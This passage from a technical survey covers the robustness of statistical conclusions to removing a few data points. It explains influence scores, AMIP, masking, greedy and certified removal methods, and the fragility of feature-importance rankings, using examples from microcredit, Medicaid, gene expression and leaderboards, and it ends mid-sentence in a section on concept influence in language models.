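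The shape depends mostly on α. It cannot exceed √(α(1 − α)), which is 0.0995 at α = 1 per cent. If the influence scores follow a normal distribution, the most negative 1 per cent average 2.67 times the noise, so the shape is 0.01 × 2.67, or about 0.0267. For the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme outliers, Broderick and colleagues obtained only 0.0022, because noise is computed from squared scores and one enormous score therefore increases the noise more than the sum. Outliers can still make a conclusion fragile by raising the noise, as the household in Mexico did.

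The next table gives approximate signal-to-noise ratios for four results, calculated from the published estimates, standard errors and sample sizes. One result comes from a study in Oregon, where a lottery decided who could apply for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Coverage raised the share of people who did not describe their health as poor by 9.9 percentage points.

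| Result | Standard errors from zero | Data points | Signal-to-noise ratio | Removed to change the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcredit in Mexico, profit | 0.8 | 16,600 | 0.006 | 0.01% |
| Progresa, households that were not poor | 2.3 | 4,300 | 0.035 | 0.70% |
| Medicaid in Oregon, health not poor | 5.5 | 23,400 | 0.036 | 0.66% |
| Progresa, poor households | 7.6 | 10,500 | 0.074 | 6.63% |

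Removing about the same share of the data reverses either the Oregon result or the result for households that were not poor, although the Oregon evidence is much stronger by the usual standard. The Oregon estimate is more than twice as many standard errors from zero as the other estimate, because its sample is over five times as large. Removing 219 people, 0.94 per cent of the Oregon sample, turned the estimated benefit into a statistically significant harm.

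### Why more data may not help

A 95% confidence interval includes zero when Δ/σψ is at most 1.96/√N, a threshold that shrinks as N grows. The AMIP threshold, Tα, instead approaches a constant. In a random sample, most of the positive and negative influences cancel, and they cancel more completely as the sample grows. AMIP removes only points that push the result in the same direction, so their influences don't cancel.

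For an estimate that just reaches significance, the signal-to-noise ratio is 1.96/√N. With normally distributed influence scores, removing 1 per cent of the data can change its sign if

1.96/√N < 0.0267, which means N > about 5,400.

Getting a significant result of the opposite sign requires twice the shift, which becomes possible at about 21,600 observations. With a million observations, removing 1 per cent of them can change the sign of an estimate that is 26 standard errors from zero.

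These thresholds depend on the shape. In votes between two closely matched models, all votes have nearly the same influence, so the shape at 1 per cent is about 0.01. A lead that just reaches significance then becomes reversible once there are about 38,400 votes, rather than 5,400.

Removing a small share of the data can change a result's sign even when the statistical model is exactly right and the data contain no mistakes. Broderick and colleagues simulated a regression with a true slope of 0.5 and normally distributed inputs and errors. The noise in such a regression is approximately the standard deviation of the errors divided by that of the inputs. Each influence score is proportional to an input times an error, and products of this kind have a shape of about 0.039 at 1 per cent. Removing 1 per cent of the data can therefore shift the slope by about 0.039 times the noise, which is enough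 to change its sign once the noise exceeds about 13. If the noise is 15 and the sample contains a million points, the slope is typically 33 standard errors from zero, but removing the right 10,000 points still makes it negative.

A more sophisticated model may not help either. Broderick and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model designed for extreme profits and losses to the seven microcredit trials together. The model estimated that better access to loans increased the size of positive profits, with a 95 per cent interval that excluded zero. Removing 9 of about 35,000 households made the interval include zero.

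An analyst whose conclusion fails the test has few remedies, because the question determines the signal, and the population and estimator largely determine the noise. Broderick and colleagues suggest asking a different question or using different data.

### What fragility says about new settings

The main argument for the test is that people apply results to populations other than the one sampled. This argument is especially strong in public policy. Broderick (2025), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Check*, gives the example of policymakers extending microcredit to other places or later years. If removing 15 households out of 16,500 can turn no detectable effect into a significant gain, even a slight difference between populations might matter.

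Broderick and colleagues add that an average may be the wrong summary. A farmer whose whole harvest came from one plant would still have the harvest, but a programme that made one household rich and all the others destitute might raise average profit, and few people would call it a success. Influence scores can reveal that an average depends on such a household.

One objection is that no ordinary change of population would remove exactly the most damaging points. Losing a random 1 per cent of the data typically moves an estimate by about a tenth of its standard error. With 5,400 observations and normally distributed scores, removing the most damaging 1 per cent moves it by 1.96 standard errors, about 20 times as far. With a million observations, it moves the estimate over 260 times as far as a random loss typically would. A neighbouring region might have fewer shopkeepers or older borrowers,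 but it is unlikely to lack only the households whose profits happened to favour one side of the comparison.

Some data losses depend on the outcome. Households with large debts may avoid the survey, or a researcher may choose exclusion rules that favour a hoped-for result. The worst case is much more relevant here than when data are lost at random. Konrad and Kuschnig suggest limiting future searches to particular kinds of sets, such as clusters of data points or consecutive periods. A search limited to whole villages or whole months would be closer to how populations really differ.

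Findings of no effect fail this test especially easily. For any fixed α, removing that share of a large enough sample can turn a non-significant result into a significant one. Even if the estimate is exactly zero, an analyst only has to move it by 1.96 standard errors, and that distance shrinks as the sample grows. With normally distributed scores and α = 1 per cent, this is again possible beyond about 5,400 observations. The Mexican trial is therefore fragile partly because it is large. For a large trial with no detectable effect, it is more useful to check whether removing a few points could produce an effect large enough to matter in practice, by setting Δ to such an effect instead of to the edge of significance.

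When a result is fragile, Broderick and colleagues advise researchers to keep the original estimate, report its sensitivity next to the standard error, and be more cautious about applying it elsewhere. They don't claim that the result is invalid or that the influential points are wrong. In a 2026 keynote on the leaderboard work of Huang and colleagues, Broderick also reported that many conclusions are robust. So the dispute is mainly about how much less to trust a conclusion when nothing seems wrong with the points that support it.

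### Testing whether the influence is excessive

Every dataset has a most influential set, and its influence is large partly because the analyst searched for it. In *Testing Most Influential Sets*, Konrad and Kuschnig (2025) developed a significance test for linear regression that accounts for this search. The null hypothesis is that sampling variation alone explains the observed maximum influence.

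The maximum influence has a different distribution from a typical value, with two main cases. If the set has a fixed size and either the inputs or the residuals have heavy tails, the maximum approaches a Fréchet distribution, in which extremely large values are fairly common. If the tails are light, or if the set grows with the sample but its share of the sample shrinks toward zero, the maximum approaches a Gumbel distribution, in which such values are rare.

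The analyst chooses between these distributions by estimating how heavy the tails are. The next step is to set the suspect points aside, divide the remaining data into blocks, find the maximum influence in each block and fit the chosen distribution to those maxima. Smaller samples have smaller maxima, so the location of a Gumbel distribution then needs an upward correction. For an observed influence δ, the Gumbel p-value is

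p = 1 − exp(−exp(−(δ − a)/b)),

where a is the location of the distribution and b is its scale.

Konrad and Kuschnig applied the test to Nunn and Puga's disputed 2012 finding that rugged terrain benefits African economies relative to those elsewhere. Earlier work had shown that removing the Seychelles together with any of four other small countries makes the effect statistically insignificant. Under the test, the influence of the Seychelles alone is excessive (p < 0.001).

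But the result depends on which set the analyst tests. Removing the Seychelles and Lesotho together changes the coefficient by 0.046, less than the 0.077 for the Seychelles alone, because removing Lesotho shifts the coefficient in the opposite direction. With a location of 0.036 and a scale of 0.007, the p-value for this pair is about 0.21. A pair can therefore pass the test even though removing it makes the finding non-significant and one of its members fails the test alone.

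In the Law School data, a common machine-learning benchmark with 20,800 records, removing 77 records changed the coefficient for the racial category "Other" from −0.041 to 0.112, and both values are significant. This change was within expected variation under the test. The 77 records are 0.4 per cent of the dataset, but the category contains 378 records, so they amount to about a fifth of the relevant group. The fraction removed can look tiny when most of the data have little bearing on the question. Removing a different set of 17 records moved the coefficient only to −0.022, but their influence was excessive under the test (p = 0.019).

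A large p-value means that samples of this kind often contain an equally influential set. It doesn't show that the conclusion would hold in a new population, since Broderick and colleagues had already shown that an ordinary sample can produce a fragile conclusion. Removing those 77 records still reverses the sign of the Law School coefficient.

A small p-value is a reason to check the points more closely, and sometimes the explanation is a simple mistake. In measurements of 1,295 sparrows, one bird changed the estimated relation between head length and leg length from 0.011 (standard error 0.030) to 0.219 (standard error 0.029). This change was excessive according to the test, and Konrad and Kuschnig suspect that someone entered the bird's two measurements in the wrong order. The Seychelles, by contrast, may be a dominant example with correct data. Konrad and Kuschnig suspect that country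 size confounds the comparison, in which case small countries such as the Seychelles would reveal a flaw in the model.

Konrad and Kuschnig regard influential sets as a natural and often informative feature of data. They designed the test to avoid false alarms, so it misses some sets whose influence is excessive. When a set fails the test, they recommend investigating why it differs and reporting the results with and without it if the conclusion depends on it. They would exclude points only for reasons such as measurement error. They also advise against trimming extreme values to match the rest of the data, because this can hide the pattern that made the points influential.

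The theory assumes that inputs and residuals are independent, and the p-values depend on tail estimates that can be unreliable in small samples. The theory also doesn't yet cover logistic regression, so an auditor can't use the test directly on a Bradley–Terry ranking.

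## Subsets that the search misses, and guarantees that none exists

Refitting without the selected points can prove that a conclusion is fragile, but a failed search does not prove that it is robust. A successful search gives an upper limit on the smallest number of removals that overturns the conclusion. Proving robustness requires a lower limit, which means ruling out every set smaller than that limit.

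Freund and Hopkins (2023), in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, found that researchers had reported upper limits on how much data must be removed to overturn a result as if they were lower limits. Eubank and Fresh, who studied how the end of segregation laws affected incarceration in the American South, used AMIP and reported that overturning their result would require removing at least 19 per cent of the data. Freund and Hopkins overturned it by removing 28 of the 504 data points, under 6 per cent. Martinez reported a minimum of 5 per cent for a finding about the economic growth figures that dictatorships publish, and Freund and Hopkins overturned it by removing only about 3 per cent.

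### An extreme outlier with a tiny influence score

Huang and colleagues tested AMIP and six other search methods on least squares regressions in which removing at most 1 per cent of the data changes the sign of a coefficient.

In one test, 1,000 points scatter around a line with a slope of −1, and a single outlier lies at x = y = 1,000,000. The fitted slope is almost exactly 1 with the outlier and −1 without it. But AMIP selected one of the ordinary points, and removing it left the slope at 0.999.

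The outlier pulls the line so close to itself that its residual is small relative to its distance. Its leverage-like term also shrinks, because its enormous x value inflates XᵀX, so the influence score, which is the product of the two, is tiny. The effect is easiest to calculate for a line through the origin. Write S for the sum of x² over the ordinary points and B for their sum of xy, and put the outlier at x = y = λ. Then

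influence score = λ²(S − B) / (S + λ²)²,

actual fall in the slope on removal = λ²(S − B) / [S(S + λ²)].

With S = 1,000 and B = −1,000, the ordinary points have a slope of −1, as in the test.

| Position of the outlier, λ | Influence score | Actual fall in the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.165 | 0.182 |
| 32 | 0.500 | 1.012 |
| 100 | 0.165 | 1.818 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000000002 | 2.000 |

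Beyond about 32, the influence score falls as the real effect grows. The score equals the real effect multiplied by one minus the leverage, so the one-step Newton correction recovers the real effect even at a million.

Huang and colleagues prove that the outlier's score also vanishes in regressions with several inputs, while an ordinary point's score can approach a positive value, so the ordinary point ranks higher. When they repeated the test without an intercept, AMIP did select the outlier, but it predicted a slope of 1.000 after removal, whereas the true slope, found by refitting, was −1.03.

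### Masking and amplification

Correcting each score for leverage doesn't prevent masking, because several points can still hide one another's influence. Huang and colleagues trace the discussion of masking in regression to *Regression Diagnostics*, a 1980 book by Belsley, Kuh and Welsch.

Their own example uses Simpson's paradox, in which pooling groups reverses the trend within each one. They drew 1,000 points around x = 0 and ten around x = 25, y = 15, with a slope of −1 inside each group. The ten distant points pull the overall slope up to 0.52, and removing them brings it down to −0.99. AMIP selected eight of these ten points and two from the larger group. It predicted that removing its selection would lower the slope to 0.46, and refitting gave 0.28. Correcting for leverage gave the same refitted slope.

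A simplified version shows why the scores are so low. All ten distant points are at exactly x = 25, y = 15, the fitted line passes through the origin, and the ordinary points have S = 250 and B = −250.

| Distant points remaining | 10 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.14 | −1.00 |

Removing one of the ten lowers the slope by only 0.007, because the other nine keep the fitted line almost where it was. Once those nine are gone, removing the last one lowers the slope by 1.14.

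Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, call this amplification. They show that removing c identical points, each with leverage h, has

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. Here c is 10 and h is 0.096, so removing all ten has 235 times the effect of removing one, whereas an additive method assumes ten times.

The general formula shows what additive methods leave out. Removing a set of points from a least squares regression changes the coefficients by exactly

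−(XᵀX)⁻¹ Xₛᵀ (I − M)⁻¹ rₛ,

where Xₛ and rₛ contain the inputs and residuals of the removed points. The matrix M has their leverages on its diagonal. Its other entries are cross-leverages, which measure how much changing the response at one point moves the prediction at another. AMIP leaves out M entirely. The leverage correction keeps the diagonal, so the individual effects are exact, but adding them up is guaranteed to give the group's effect only when the cross-leverages are zero.

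Masking can also occur when most of the data contain little information about the slope. In Huang and colleagues' poor-conditioning test, 1,000 points have nearly identical x values, with a standard deviation of about 0.03, and their y values are pure noise. Ten others near x = −1, y = −9 produce an overall slope of about 7.4. Removing those ten changes the slope to −1.04, but removing the sets that the additive methods selected lowers it only to 5.4. The ten points supplied nearly all the evidence about the slope, so the estimate of −1.04 has a standard error of about 1 and its sign is uncertain.

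Real data can have the same structure. Huang and colleagues fitted a line relating the activity of two genes across 65,539 measurements from the mouse visual cortex, where 99.5 per cent of the values for one gene were zero. Removing 172 measurements changed the slope from 0.536 to −0.003. The additive methods removed 656 measurements and lowered the slope only to 0.355. The researchers also thinned a set of house sales in Ames, Iowa, to 340, so that three homes made up just under 1 per cent of the data. Three homes with pools determined whether pool area appeared to raise or lower the price.

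### Removing one point at a time

Belsley, Kuh and Welsch proposed a stepwise remedy for masking, and Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma adapted it to removal tests in 2021. The analyst removes the most influential point, refits the model, recalculates every score, and repeats. In the Simpson's paradox test, each removal makes the remaining distant points more influential, so this greedy method finds all ten.

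Refitting also helps with what Hu and colleagues call cancellation, where removing a second point undoes some of the effect of removing the first. For example, the least squares line fitted to the points (−2, −2), (−1, −1), (0, −2), (1, 15) and (2, −10) is flat at zero. Suppose an analyst wants to raise its prediction at x = 0 by removing two points. Removing (2, −10) alone raises the prediction to 5, and removing (−2, −2) alone raises it to 1. These are the two largest individual effects, but removing both points raises the prediction to only 4. Without (2, −10), the line tilts and passes below (−2, −2), so keeping that point now raises the prediction. The greedy method recalculates the effects after the first removal and removes (0, −2) next, which raises the prediction to 8, the highest value that removing any pair can produce.

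Huang and colleagues also tested searches based on mathematical optimization. *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions* (Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) presents NetApprox, which tries many candidate fits in which the coefficient of interest is zero. For each candidate, it calculates how little data an analyst could remove to make that candidate the least squares fit. Freund and Hopkins formulated a similar problem for Gurobi, a commercial optimizer. One version removes only whole data points, while the other first allows fractions of points and then starts from that result.

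The next table counts successes on six tests after refitting: the three simulated ones, the gene and housing data, and a sample of the sparrow measurements in which one bird determines the sign. The times are for a separate simulated dataset of 75,000 points with 50 inputs.

| Method | Tests passed | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| AMIP | 1 of 6 | 0.03 seconds |
| Adding leverage-corrected effects | 2 of 6 | 0.05 seconds |
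| Greedy, with influence scores | 5 of 6 | 63 seconds |
| Greedy, with leverage-corrected effects | 6 of 6 | 76 seconds |
| NetApprox | 5 of 6 | 60 minutes |
| Gurobi, whole points only | 1 of 6 | 4 minutes |
| Gurobi, starting from fractions | 4 of 6 | 66 minutes with only 10 inputs |

Huang and colleagues chose the tests to expose failures, so these counts don't estimate how often each method fails in practice. They also found ecological datasets on which every method succeeded. When the additive methods failed, the decisive points had very high leverage, so a scatter plot or a plot of leverage against residuals would have revealed them. An analyst who has a minute of computing time has little reason to rely on AMIP alone for a regression of this size.

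Refitting also helps with models other than least squares. Hu and colleagues compared greedy removal with selecting all the points at once, using logistic regression on one dataset and a small neural network on images of handwritten digits. Greedy removal had the larger average effect at every set size they tried. For the network, they had to approximate the repeated retraining to keep the computation manageable.

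### Where the greedy method fails

The greedy method never puts a point back, so it can't undo a bad first choice. If one cluster has the largest joint effect but a point outside it has the largest individual effect, the method wrongly removes the outside point first. Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the analyst wants to remove only two points.

Moitra and Rohatgi built a dataset of 1,000 points in which a small group supplies all the variation in the input of interest. The full regression leaves these points with very small residuals, so each has little influence on its own. When the group was small, the greedy method removed about 30 times as many points as NetApprox.

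Moitra and Rohatgi found a similar failure in data on 506 census tracts around Boston. They estimated how zoning for large lots affected house values, controlling for crime. NetApprox eliminated the estimated effect by removing 27 per cent of the tracts, whereas the greedy method removed 90 per cent. But NetApprox had removed every tract with any such zoning. The remaining data contain no evidence about the zoning's effect, so a coefficient of zero fits as well as any other, which Moitra and Rohatgi count as overturning the conclusion. An auditor can check for this separately by counting the points where the input differs from its most common value.

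Huang and colleagues considered only removals of up to 1 per cent of the data and found no realistic case in which the greedy method with leverage-corrected effects failed. The Boston result does not contradict this, because it involved a much larger share of the data. The finding makes the greedy method a good search tool, but the method still gives only an upper limit.

### Proving that no small set exists

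Moitra and Rohatgi show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the running time of any method that always finds the exact minimum must grow as a power of the number of points, with an exponent at least proportional to the number of inputs. Their practical method for finding a lower limit on the minimum divides the possible coefficients into regions and solves a simpler optimization problem in each. The number of regions grows so fast with the number of inputs that they used at most three inputs.

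Within that limit, the method works fairly well. In 116 of 156 Boston regressions with two inputs each, the upper and lower limits were within a factor of two of each other. Some conclusions held no matter which half of the data was removed. In another regression, which controlled for house size and highway access, removing 38 tracts eliminated the zoning effect, and the lower limit proved that at least 23 had to be removed.

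Freund and Hopkins found that the exact minimum is easy to compute for a trial that compares a treated group with an untreated one. The best way to turn a positive effect negative is to remove the highest outcomes from the treated group and the lowest from the untreated group. There are only k + 1 ways to divide k removals between the groups, so a computer can check them all. The method handles millions of data points and gives exact minimums for the seven microcredit trials, several of them below the number AMIP had found. A similar method works for studies that compare how two groups change over time.

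For more general regressions, their Gurobi method brought the two limits within 1 per cent of each other in 94 per cent of the Boston examples with two inputs. It gave no useful lower limit for the incarceration data (48 inputs) or the growth data (211 inputs). They also developed an eigenvalue-based method that could certify simulated data with four inputs but did not improve the results on any of their real datasets.

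*Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2024) made lower limits practical for regressions with hundreds of inputs. Its algorithm, ACRE, splits the effect of removing a set of points into the sum of their influence scores and the error in that sum. It calculates the largest value the total could have for any set of k points. If that value is too small to change the sign, no set of k points can change it. The guarantee holds without assumptions about where the data came from.

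Categories cause difficulty because removing every member of a small category leaves its coefficient undefined. Rubinstein and Hopkins took a simulated dataset whose regression sign survived the removal of any 158 points, then slightly changed an input that marked membership of a category containing about 1 per cent of the data. The result became extremely fragile, but neither AMIP nor the greedy method detected the change. A second algorithm, OHARE, treats categories separately and can certify datasets that contain them.

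The table below gives four of their 14 results. The AMIP and greedy columns show how many removals each method needed to change the sign, and the last column shows the smallest number that OHARE could not rule out. The AMIP counts differ somewhat from those Broderick and colleagues reported for the same cash-transfer and Medicaid studies.

| Regression | Data points | Inputs | AMIP | Greedy | Certified minimum |
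|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth figures and democracy | 3,895 | 209 | 136 | 110 | 29 |
| Progresa, not poor, earliest period | 4,543 | 18 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Progresa, poor, last period | 10,368 | 18 | 570 | 555 | 178 |
| Medicaid in Oregon, health not poor | 23,361 | 18 | 149 | 149 | 40 |

For the growth data, the true minimum is between 29 and 110 removals, or 0.7 to 2.8 per cent of the data. For the earliest Progresa period, both limits are five, so the minimum is exactly five removals. The calculations took between 4 seconds and about 9 minutes on one processor core. Memory is a tighter constraint than time because the program stores three tables, each with a row and a column for every data point. A machine with 64 gigabytes can therefore handle only about 30,000 points.

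### When least squares should be robust

Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025), in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, study how much removing points can change regression coefficients, without reference to a particular dataset. They assume that the points are drawn independently from one distribution, that extreme values are rare, and that no combination of inputs is nearly constant. Under these conditions, the largest change that removals can cause approaches zero as the sample grows if the share of points removed also approaches zero, but not if that share stays fixed.

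This fits the earlier finding that removing 1 per cent can reverse a result even in a huge, well-behaved sample. If influence scores are normally distributed, removing the most damaging 0.1 per cent shifts the estimate only about an eighth as far. Azar and colleagues also show that removing k points adds error of at most the same order as the usual estimation error when k is well below √(np)/log n, for n points and p inputs. With 10,000 points and 10 inputs, that expression is about 34, though the theorem leaves out a constant factor. Even a small shift can change the sign of a coefficient that is close to zero.

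If removing a few data points changes the coefficients greatly, one of the assumptions has probably failed. In the Progresa data, many of the households that AMIP selected had consumption 5 or 10 standard deviations above the average, and some were more than 20 above. In the growth data, the selected points came from only a few countries and years, so they were not independent.

Azar and colleagues then replaced squared loss with Huber loss. Changing the sign of the Progresa effects took roughly two to six times as many removals, and the estimates stayed close to the originals. For the growth data, it took over 50 per cent more removals. A robust estimator can therefore reduce fragility caused by extreme values, but it gives less weight to the households that consume the most, which count fully in an average effect.

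### What this leaves for votes

All these guarantees apply to least squares. Rubinstein and Hopkins describe least squares as a stepping stone to logistic regression, which includes the Bradley–Terry model. Proofs are harder for logistic regression because the curvature of its loss changes with the fit, so removing a vote also changes the weight of the remaining votes.

Votes can't produce an outlier at a million, because no input or residual exceeds 1 in size, but they can still produce amplification. In the earlier example of a new model with ten votes against a single opponent, each vote has a leverage of 0.1. The product ch in Hu and colleagues' formula is therefore 1, and the predicted effect of removing all ten votes is infinite. Actually removing them leaves the new model's score undefined, because no votes then connect it to the other models.

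For two models, the vote tally is enough to show whether removing a given number of votes could change the ranking. With many models, an auditor can check whether any single removal changes the ranking by refitting without each vote in turn. Votes between the same two models with the same outcome are interchangeable in a plain Bradley–Terry fit, so one refit covers all of them. A leaderboard of 100 models has at most 9,900 such kinds of vote if there are no ties, so checking every pair of removals is also feasible. That takes about 49 million refits, but checking every set of five would take about 8 × 10¹⁷.

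## Data points that decide which features look important

A removal test can target any number computed from a fitted model, including a feature's importance. A bank may want to know whether income or debt matters more to its loan model, and a biologist may want to know which genes differ most between sick and healthy tissue. Both answers come from fitted models, so a few data points may decide them.

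In a regression, the quantities of interest that AMIP handles include the size and sign of a coefficient and the order of two coefficients. If θ₁ and θ₂ are both positive and θ₁ is larger, the order reverses when the gap θ₁ − θ₂ falls below zero. If the signs may differ, the analyst uses the gap between the absolute values.

Coefficients are comparable only if the features share a scale, so analysts often multiply each one by its feature's standard deviation. A data point can then affect the ranking through the standard deviation as well as the coefficient. Suppose a feature has 100 values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and we add a data point that has a value of 20 and lies exactly on the fitted line. The coefficient doesn't change, but the standard deviation rises to 2.2, so the feature looks more than twice as important.

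### One point out of four

The following data are small enough to check by hand. The model is y = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, with no intercept.

| Point | x₁ | x₂ | y | Residual | Leverage | Influence on θ₁ − θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 4 | −1 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| D | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

XᵀX is 3 times the identity matrix and Xᵀy is (15, 12), so the coefficients are 5 and 4, and the first feature looks more important. D's influence score predicts that removing D will lower the gap between the coefficients from 1 to 1/3, which would keep the first feature ahead. Dividing the score by one minus D's leverage gives a fall of 2, to −1, which puts the second feature ahead. Refitting without D confirms this, giving coefficients of 4 and 5 and a model that fits A, B and C exactly.

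At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the model predicts 9 with or without D. An auditor who used this prediction as the quantity of interest would give D a score of zero, even though D determines which feature gets more credit.

Points where the features rise and fall together, like C, help in estimating the sum of the coefficients but not much in estimating their difference, so the features' order of importance is fragile when they are correlated. Suppose both features have a standard deviation of 1, and the inputs and errors are normally distributed. In a large sample, removing the most damaging 1 per cent of points can shift the gap between the coefficients by about 0.055 error standard deviations if the features are uncorrelated, but by about 0.39 if their correlation is 0.98.

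### From parameters to attributions

In a neural network, no single coefficient belongs to a feature, so analysts compute an attribution, a number for how much each feature contributed to a prediction. If the attribution I(θ) is a smooth function of the parameters, the chain rule gives the influence of training point n:

dI/dwₙ = −∇Iᵀ H⁻¹gₙ + ∂I/∂wₙ.

The second term is zero unless the attribution also uses the training data directly, as the standard deviations above do. To compare two features, the analyst sets I to the difference between their attributions.

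A simple gradient-based attribution is ∂f/∂xⱼ, the rate at which the model's output f changes with feature j. To compute ∇I, we then differentiate f once with respect to the input and once with respect to the parameters, which standard software can do. In logistic regression, the attribution is p(1 − p)θⱼ, where p is the predicted probability. With θⱼ = 2, it is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.18 when p is 0.9. A training point that shifts only the intercept changes p, so it can change how important a feature looks for a particular case.

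Shapley values measure how much each feature contributes to a model's prediction, just as Data Shapley measures how much each training example contributes to its accuracy. If the input and the values that replace missing features are fixed, each Shapley value is a weighted sum of predictions, so its gradient is the same weighted sum of their gradients. In the four-point example, with missing features set to zero, the Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ at x₁ = x₂ = 1 are 5 and 4 when the model is trained with D, and 4 and 5 when it is trained without D.

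*Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations* (Artelt and Hammer, 2024) studies a related quantity, the cost of recourse, which is how much a rejected loan applicant, for example, would have to change to be accepted. Its algorithm trains a network on one example at a time, recomputes the cost after each step, and attributes the change to that example. It repeats this over many passes and several random starts. Computing the exact cost at every step would take too long, so the algorithm uses the gap between the network's two output scores instead. The same method can look for examples that widen the difference in cost between men and women. Later steps may undo the effect of an earlier one, so removing a high-scoring example and retraining may have a much smaller effect.

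### Why trees need retraining

A decision tree repeatedly splits the data on whichever feature reduces the error most. A common importance measure adds up the reductions from each feature's splits. Suppose income would reduce the error by 100 and wealth by 99, and the two are so alike that after splitting on one, splitting on the other reduces the error very little. The tree splits on income, which gets an importance of 100, while wealth gets nearly 0. If removing one person from the data lowers income's reduction to 98 and leaves wealth's at 99, the tree splits on wealth instead, and income's importance falls to nearly 0.

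A derivative misses this jump because a very small change in that person's weight doesn't change the split. Holding the splits fixed makes the importances smooth but rules out the change in split that matters. The auditor therefore has to retrain without the suspect points, or use a method that tracks how close the second-best split came to being chosen. Averaging many trees, as a random forest does, makes the jumps smaller.

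### A few cells and the top ten gene sets

Rankings also change in jumps, but influence scores can still help an analyst choose which points to remove. Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?*, studied 1,440 mucus-producing cells from the gut, taken from 12 healthy people and 14 with ulcerative colitis. For each of 10,502 genes, a regression estimated how much its activity differed between diseased and healthy cells. Biologists usually summarise such results by ranking gene sets (groups of genes with a shared function) according to whether they contain more significant genes than expected by chance. As when ranking the inputs to a predictive model, this means comparing many fitted effects to find the top ones, though here the effects are differences between two groups.

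The researchers first calculated the influence of every cell on every gene's result. The regression adjusts for each cell's total measured activity using an average over all the cells, so they added a direct term like ∂I/∂wₙ above. The original fits and the influence scores took 2 minutes and 39 seconds, whereas refitting without each cell in turn would have taken almost 51 hours.

To change the ranking, they looked for genes close to the significance threshold, both in the top ten sets and in those ranked 11 to 30. Starting from each cell in turn, they built groups by repeatedly adding the cell that would do most to push these genes across the threshold in the desired direction. They then removed the most promising groups and reran the analysis.

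Removing one cell displaced two of the top ten sets among genes that were more active in diseased cells, and a different cell or group could do more among genes that were less active:

| Cells removed | Top-ten sets displaced, more active genes | Top-ten sets displaced, less active genes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 28 | 5 | 6 |

For the more active genes, 14 cells were enough to displace five sets. The search could have missed more damaging groups, so these are minimum effects. Another search method did find 28 cells that displaced seven sets among the less active genes.

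The significance of individual genes was also fragile. Under one of the significance tests, 213 genes, or 8 per cent of the significant ones, were predicted to lose significance if a single cell was removed. Shiffman and colleagues checked 127 of these predictions by rerunning the full analysis, and all were correct. The direction of the effects was much more stable. No significant gene's effect was predicted to change sign when up to 1 per cent of the cells were removed.

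The influential cells may be correct and biologically interesting. Many of the displaced sets match functions that earlier work linked to particular subtypes of these cells, so the disease may have changed the mix of subtypes as well as the activity within each. Other possible causes include contamination and mislabelled cells. The results come from one dataset, and the analysis treats cells from the same person as independent, so it is unclear how common such fragility is.

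### Groups of training data

When the training data come from several hospitals or periods, an analyst may care more about a whole group than a single record. Brandsæter and Glad (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, divide the training data into groups and compute a Shapley value for each. The payoff for a set of groups is the prediction of a model trained only on those groups. Because the method retrains the model, it works for trees as well as neural networks. Ten groups have 1,024 combinations, including the empty one, so with more groups they sample random orders of the groups instead.

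Their method explains a prediction, but an auditor could use a feature importance as the payoff. In the four-point example, let A, B and C form one group and D another, with the gap θ₁ − θ₂ as the payoff. The gap is −1 for ABC alone and 1 for all four points. D alone can't determine two coefficients, but the smallest ones that fit it are 1 and −1, a gap of 2. Setting the gap for no data to 0, the Shapley value of D is

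½[(2 − 0) + (1 − (−1))] = 2,

and that of ABC is −1. The values add up to the full gap of 1, and only D favours the first feature. The calculation also exposes a weakness: half of D's value comes from a model trained on one point, which nobody would use.

Brandsæter later presented the method for clusters of training data and recommended it as a complement to feature importance. Feature importance can show that a prediction depends on income, but not which hospital's or bank's records led the model to use it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) combines the two kinds of explanation by marking the parts of training images that affected a prediction on a test image.

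### Changing the data, the input or the model

Small changes to the input can also make an explanation unstable, even when the training data and model stay the same. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) derives limits on how much the attributions can change. "Removal" here means withholding a feature from the model, not deleting a training example. For a small change in the input, the attributions change by at most a constant times the size of that change, and the constant is larger for models whose predictions change steeply. In the paper's experiments, penalizing large weights during training made the attributions more stable.

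A second result covers changes to the model. If f and f′ are two models with d features, their Shapley attributions for the same input differ by a distance of at most

2√d × max |f − f′|,

where the maximum runs over all possible inputs. This result is relevant to removal tests because retraining without some data turns f into f′. However, the limit says nothing about which data to remove or how much the predictions will change.

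In the four-point example, the models with and without D differ by x₁ − x₂. If both inputs stay between −1 and 1, the largest difference is 2, so the limit on how far the attributions can move is 2√2 × 2, or about 5.7. They move by only √2, or about 1.4. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are often far too high. The limit still shows why checking one prediction isn't enough, because the two models agree at x₁ = x₂ = 1 but the attributions also depend on inputs where they disagree.

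### Concept directions in language models

Individual words are often too narrow to serve as features for a language model, because an auditor may care about a broader trait, such as flattery or malice, that many different words can express. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) represents such a trait by a direction v in the model's internal activations. If a(x) is the list of activations at one layer for text x, the inner product v · a(x) measures how strongly the trait is active. Researchers can find v by training a simple classifier on the activations, or with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a small number of active components.

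Concept Influence uses v · a(x) as the quantity of interest in place of the loss on a test answer. Apart from the sign convention, the score of a training example is

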